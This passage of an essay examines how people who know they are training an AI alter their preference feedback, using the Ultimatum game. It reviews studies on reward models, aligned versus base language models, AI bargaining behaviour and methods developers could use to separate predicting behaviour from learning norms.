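The AI may never correct its mistake. If it always makes the offer it estimates is best, it stops offering $3 and gets no new evidence about how people respond to that offer. If it occasionally offers $3 to people who aren't training it, their responses will gradually lead it back to offering $3, undoing what its trainers taught it.

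The same data have a different effect on an AI that imitates the responders and answers offers on someone's behalf. It will accept $3 half the time instead of three quarters of the time. If proposers keep offering $3, the person it plays for earns $1.50 on average instead of $2.25. If proposers learn how it behaves, their best offer is $4, and that person earns $3.40 on average. So the altered data hurt that person at first and help only if proposers adapt. To make offers too, the AI would need an extra rule, such as offering others only what it would accept itself.

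A reward model would learn a different preference from the altered choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the ordinary choices imply that taking $2 is worth 0.41 more than both players getting nothing, whereas the altered choices imply that it is worth 0.62 less.

### The argument that this is a bias

It seems natural to call the altered data biased. The argument has three premises:

1. Preference data should record what people prefer.
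2. What people prefer is what they choose when they aren't teaching anyone.
3. People choose differently when they know they are training an AI.

If all three are true, the altered data mislead the model. Treiman and colleagues similarly warn that people's choices during training may not match their "baseline preferences".

There is good evidence that people choose differently in the Ultimatum game when they know their choices will train an AI. The evidence is weaker for sharing games, and nobody has compared chatbot ratings given with and without that knowledge.

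Ordinary choices may not fully reveal what people prefer. A tenant may pay an unfair fee because she needs the flat, and still want the law to ban such fees. Her payment shows that she prefers the flat with the fee to no flat, but not what she thinks landlords should charge. Similarly, a responder who takes $2 in ordinary play prefers $2 to nothing, but she may not want an AI to offer people $2. Her ordinary choices reveal her preference about the round, but not her preference about how the AI should behave.

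People's ordinary choices also depend on the situation. They reject fewer low offers when the sums are large, so there is no single ordinary acceptance rate. A developer who wants a model to learn ordinary behaviour has to choose which situation to copy.

Whether the data should record this kind of preference depends on what the developer is building. A tool that tells a buyer how low a price the seller will accept has to predict behaviour, and the altered data would make its predictions less accurate. An AI that divides money among people on their behalf should arguably follow the standards those people endorse. People who give up money to discourage a $2 offer reveal something about those standards that their ordinary choices would have hidden.

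### Predicting people and following their norms

A model can get better at one of these jobs while getting worse at the other. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of language models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, usually trained further on human preferences. The researchers gave both models the history of a game, measured the probability each assigned to the human player's possible next choices, and checked these predictions against 10,050 real decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games.

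The base model predicted people's behaviour better in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22. In games people played only once, however, the aligned model predicted better in 57 comparisons and the base model in 14. The advantage also switched during bargaining, which resembled a longer Ultimatum game. Aligned models predicted the first round better, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models were better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that preference training pushes models towards behaviour people approve of and away from things people actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating.

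This is good evidence that the two targets can differ, but it concerns trained models, not raters. Nobody knows whether the people who supplied the preference data altered their answers, and sincere raters would also tend to mark down a bluffing chatbot. "Normative" also has two meanings here. In the one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues measured it by closeness to the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no self-interested player would gain by changing only their own choice. In the Ultimatum game, a player following that standard would accept $1, while a player following a norm of fairness would refuse it. An AI could therefore become more normative in one sense and less so in the other.

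### Objections to learning norms from altered feedback

Someone who accepts that an AI should follow endorsed norms can still object to teaching it those norms this way. People disagree about what is fair, and training may not settle the disagreement as a vote would. Suppose an AI proposes how to split $10, and 45% of people refuse any offer below $5 while the other 55% accept $1. An AI trained to keep as much as it can will offer $5, because that leaves it with $5 every time, while offering $1 earns it an average of only $4.95 (0.55 × $9). Everyone is then offered what the stricter group demands, although most people would have accepted less.

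Some of the lessons may also be bad. Treiman and colleagues give the example of doctors who train an AI to agree with their diagnoses, which could make the doctors less open to evidence that they are wrong. Such doctors may sincerely think they are improving the system.

Raters who exaggerate can gain extra weight too. In the first example, if 3% of people refused every offer of $3 or less and everyone else answered as usual, the AI would switch to $4, following a norm taught by a few determined people. Median-based rules limit this problem, but they ignore how strongly people feel.

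Another difficulty is that what a model learns depends on how the experimenter describes the situation. In the Frankfurt sharing experiments, students became clearly more generous only when they might end up in the other person's position. Klockmann and colleagues compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, but they also consider that pessimistic students may have overestimated the risk of a bad swap and insured themselves against it. They favour the first explanation because a swap could just as well have helped the student deciding, who was often the poorer of the two.

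A defender of learned norms could argue that developers should deliberately choose the fairest description, such as one that puts people behind the veil of ignorance. Developers who do this also partly choose the answer, and they should say so instead of presenting the result as what people want.

### Explicit rules

Klockmann and colleagues would rather not rely on pooled choices. They argue that people are poor models of ethical behaviour because selfishness is so common, and that an AI trained to imitate them will reproduce their unfairness. Since the deciders didn't change their behaviour for the sake of strangers, Klockmann and colleagues expect people whose data are a small part of a large set to be even less likely to do so. They suggest adding basic moral guidelines to the system through ordinary programming. They think this is especially important in societies with little mobility,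 where people can be confident they will never end up in a worse position.

In the $10 example, a developer could train the AI on ordinary acceptance rates and add the rule "never offer less than $4". The AI would then make the same offers as one that learned from altered data, but its predictions would be right. The rule would also still apply if the AI later learned from new players. Separating the norm from the prediction also lets people see the norm and argue about it.

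Klockmann and colleagues say the choice of guidelines should reflect studies of people's moral preferences, both universal and culture-specific. People who take part in such studies may also know that their answers will shape an AI, so they may alter those answers too. The problem is easier to deal with in these studies, because a question about what an AI should do invites people to think about its effects. Rules work best when the situation is simple. "Never offer less than $4" is easy to program, while "don't flatter people" requires a model that can recognise flattery, which it will probably learn to do from human judgements.

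### Language models in the Ultimatum game

Language models learn from text as well as from human feedback. They don't all play the Ultimatum game alike. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. The researchers repeated each combination 50 times and also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept.

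| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People typically offer around 40%, so two models were far more generous than people and one was close to purely selfish. Offers also varied widely between situations. The larger Llama model offered about 70 percentage points less when advising a person than when playing for itself. Four of the six models offered a smaller share when more money was at stake, as people do.

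Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the models gave up as proposers, assuming that people accept offers of at least 25%, so that a model can lose money by offering too little as well as too much. All the models fell well short of the highest possible income in at least some situations. Many of the models' explanations for generous offers stressed the danger of rejection. One, from Mistral, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9.

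The researchers suspect that RLHF made some models too polite to bargain well, but they did not test this and had no versions of the models from before that training. Five of the six were "instruct" models, which developers train to act as assistants, and their average offers ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%, so such training doesn't lead to one way of playing. The results also don't show that raters altered their feedback. People who know they are training an AI reject more low offers, whereas four of these models would accept less than a fifth of the money.

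The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested rejected more unfair offers after a prompt meant to induce sadness or disgust, as human players have done in some studies. It suggests the models may have learned this from published descriptions of the experiments. Araujo and Uhlig think such copying played little part in their own results, judging by the reasons the models gave, but they warn that these reasons don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. Five of their six models were small enough to run on a consumer laptop, so their results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

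### When fair AI players change people

Altered data is inaccurate only if people's ordinary behaviour stays the same after they start dealing with the AI, and that behaviour may change. Treiman's participants kept rejecting low offers after the training ended. People who get used to offers of $4 might also begin to refuse $3, and then the AI's prediction that only half of them accept $3 could come true.

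Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, studied this possibility with a mathematical model. In the model, 100 simulated human proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and 100 simulated human responders either accept anything or insist on 50%. Each tends to copy whoever in their role earns more. The researchers then added AI players that always behave fairly, either as generous proposers or as strict responders.

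Strict AI responders did much more to spread fairness than generous AI proposers. A proposer who offers 10% keeps 90% if everyone accepts, but averages only 45% if half of the responders refuse. Offering half then earns more, so human proposers start to do it. A generous AI proposer doesn't give human responders a reason to become stricter. Responders who accept everything still earn more than those who insist on half, because they also collect the stingy offers.

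When people almost always copied higher earners, about 58 strict AI responders were enough to make everyone fair, but no number of generous AI proposers could do it. A third kind of AI did it with only about eight players. It predicted what each responder would accept and offered half only to those who insisted on it, so responders earned more by being strict. This works in the model partly because the AI is given every responder's threshold in advance.

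If the model is right, an AI that imitates people who reject low offers could change society more than one that learns to make fair offers. But Song and colleagues tested only simulated people, who have no feelings about fairness and respond only to who earns more. The result is a reason to check whether people's behaviour changes after an AI is released, and to update the AI's predictions if it does.

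### Stating the target

A developer can deal with much of this before collecting any data by writing down what the model is for. The awareness effect is an error to remove if the model should predict what people do, but it may be useful information if the model should follow norms that people endorse. Writing down the purpose takes very little effort, but it may force an uncomfortable choice, because many products need to do both. A negotiating assistant, for example, has to predict what the other side will do and also treat them decently.

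The target also affects how much to tell raters. For a model of norms, the developer should explain exactly how the AI will use raters' answers, since they can hardly teach well without knowing what it will learn. For a model of behaviour, a detailed explanation may give raters more ways to distort the result. The developer should still tell them the truth about how it will use their data, so it has to correct for the distortion in some other way.

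The best evidence that the target matters comes from Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They showed people online comments and pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and invented a rule for each of these four categories, such as a school's policy on meals. Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. Others read the rule and judged whether the meal broke it. Each category had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item under each condition.

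People who answered the factual questions implied more violations than people who judged the rule directly, although the answers should have matched because the rules depended only on those facts. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and under 8 points for clothes and comments. Telling the first group what the judgement was about did not remove the gap. Models trained on the factual answers then found more violations than human judges did in all four settings. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting new labels for each purpose costs more than reusing old ones.

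These participants weren't trying to influence an AI, as far as anyone knows. The experiment shows that people's sincere answers to one question can be wrong when used to answer another, and that a model trained on those answers makes the same mistake.

### Asking two questions

Developers could ask "What would you do?" and "What should the AI do?" separately. In the Ultimatum game, a participant would say whether she would take $3, and then whether an AI should offer it. Someone who wanted to teach the AI could do so in the second answer and would have less reason to distort the first. This requires twice as many answers, or twice as many people if the developer doesn't want one answer to influence the other. No published study appears to have tried asking both questions of people who know they are training an AI.

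Small changes in a question's wording can change how people answer it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare two routes for a vehicle on a grid. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly but significantly in the intended direction, while the one about decision-making had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with ten people per group, a question designed to encourage one way of judging instead moved people significantly toward another. Developers should therefore test any new wording on a small group first.

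Developers already ask the second question in some form. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 people imagined they were instructing a language model and described how it should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses their answers and treats them as first thoughts, shaped by what people had recently seen in the media, rather than settled views.

Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that people communicate their preferences to an AI better by making choices than by writing prompts. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt did, and when people could use either method, they often picked the less accurate one. The question about what the AI should do may therefore work better as a choice, such as "Should the AI offer $3 or $4?"

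It is also important to ask about the AI rather than about people in general. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK how appropriate it was to give away each possible share of £10. Participants rated an equal split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when a language model chose them, by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The equal split was one of the eight, so some participants may have disliked the model deciding at all. In a second experiment, in the US, participants were about as willing to let a language model reject an offer as to let a person reject it.

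Niszczota and Antoniou paid a bonus to participants whose rating matched the most common one. This method hides minority opinions, so it is a poor way to learn what each rater thinks. But it suits a developer who wants to know the shared norm, and a participant who misreports to push her own view risks losing the bonus. The bonus was only £0.50, so it wouldn't stop someone determined to do this.

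### Keeping a comparison group

A developer can measure the awareness effect as Treiman and colleagues did, by collecting some answers from people who aren't training an AI. About 60 people in each group is usually enough to detect a gap of 25 percentage points, like the one in the $10 example, but detecting a small gap takes far more people.

Secretly training on an "uninformed" group's data would be wrong unless its members had agreed to it. Without that agreement, the developer pays for data it can't train on, and people may be less careful if they know nothing depends on their answers. The group should also exclude people who have recently trained an AI, because the effect can last beyond the training.

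The comparison gives an average correction, not one for each rater. That correction may go out of date if the task, the instructions or the public's view of AI changes.

### Treating the rater as a teacher

The most ambitious approach is to build the teaching motive into the model. In the $10 example, the natural logarithm of the odds of acceptance falls by 1.1 for an offer of $1, by 1.0 for $2 and by 1.1 for $3 when people know that they are training the AI. A developer could therefore describe all three changes fairly well with a single "teaching" term of about 1.1:

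log-odds of acceptance = value of accepting − teaching term

The developer could keep both the value of accepting, which predicts ordinary play, and the teaching term. The teaching term shows which offers people are trying to discourage, so an AI that follows norms can use it.

This works only with outside information. If a developer has data only from people who knew about the training, an acceptance rate of 50% for $3 could equally mean that they value accepting at 1.1 and are teaching with a strength of 1.1, or that they are indifferent between accepting and rejecting and aren't teaching at all. With a comparison group, the developer could tell which is true. Otherwise the developer has to assume how people teach, and in the experiments with virtual dogs, a learner did badly when its assumptions about what its trainer meant by praise were wrong.

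Even with a comparison group, the teaching term also includes everything else that changes when people learn that their feedback will train an AI. Some of the extra rejections may come from feeling watched or from a stronger gut reaction to unfairness, and the developer would mistake these for deliberate teaching. Researchers have used simple simulated tasks to test learners that interpret feedback as teaching, but no published study appears to have tested one on chatbot ratings from people who knew the ratings would be used for training.
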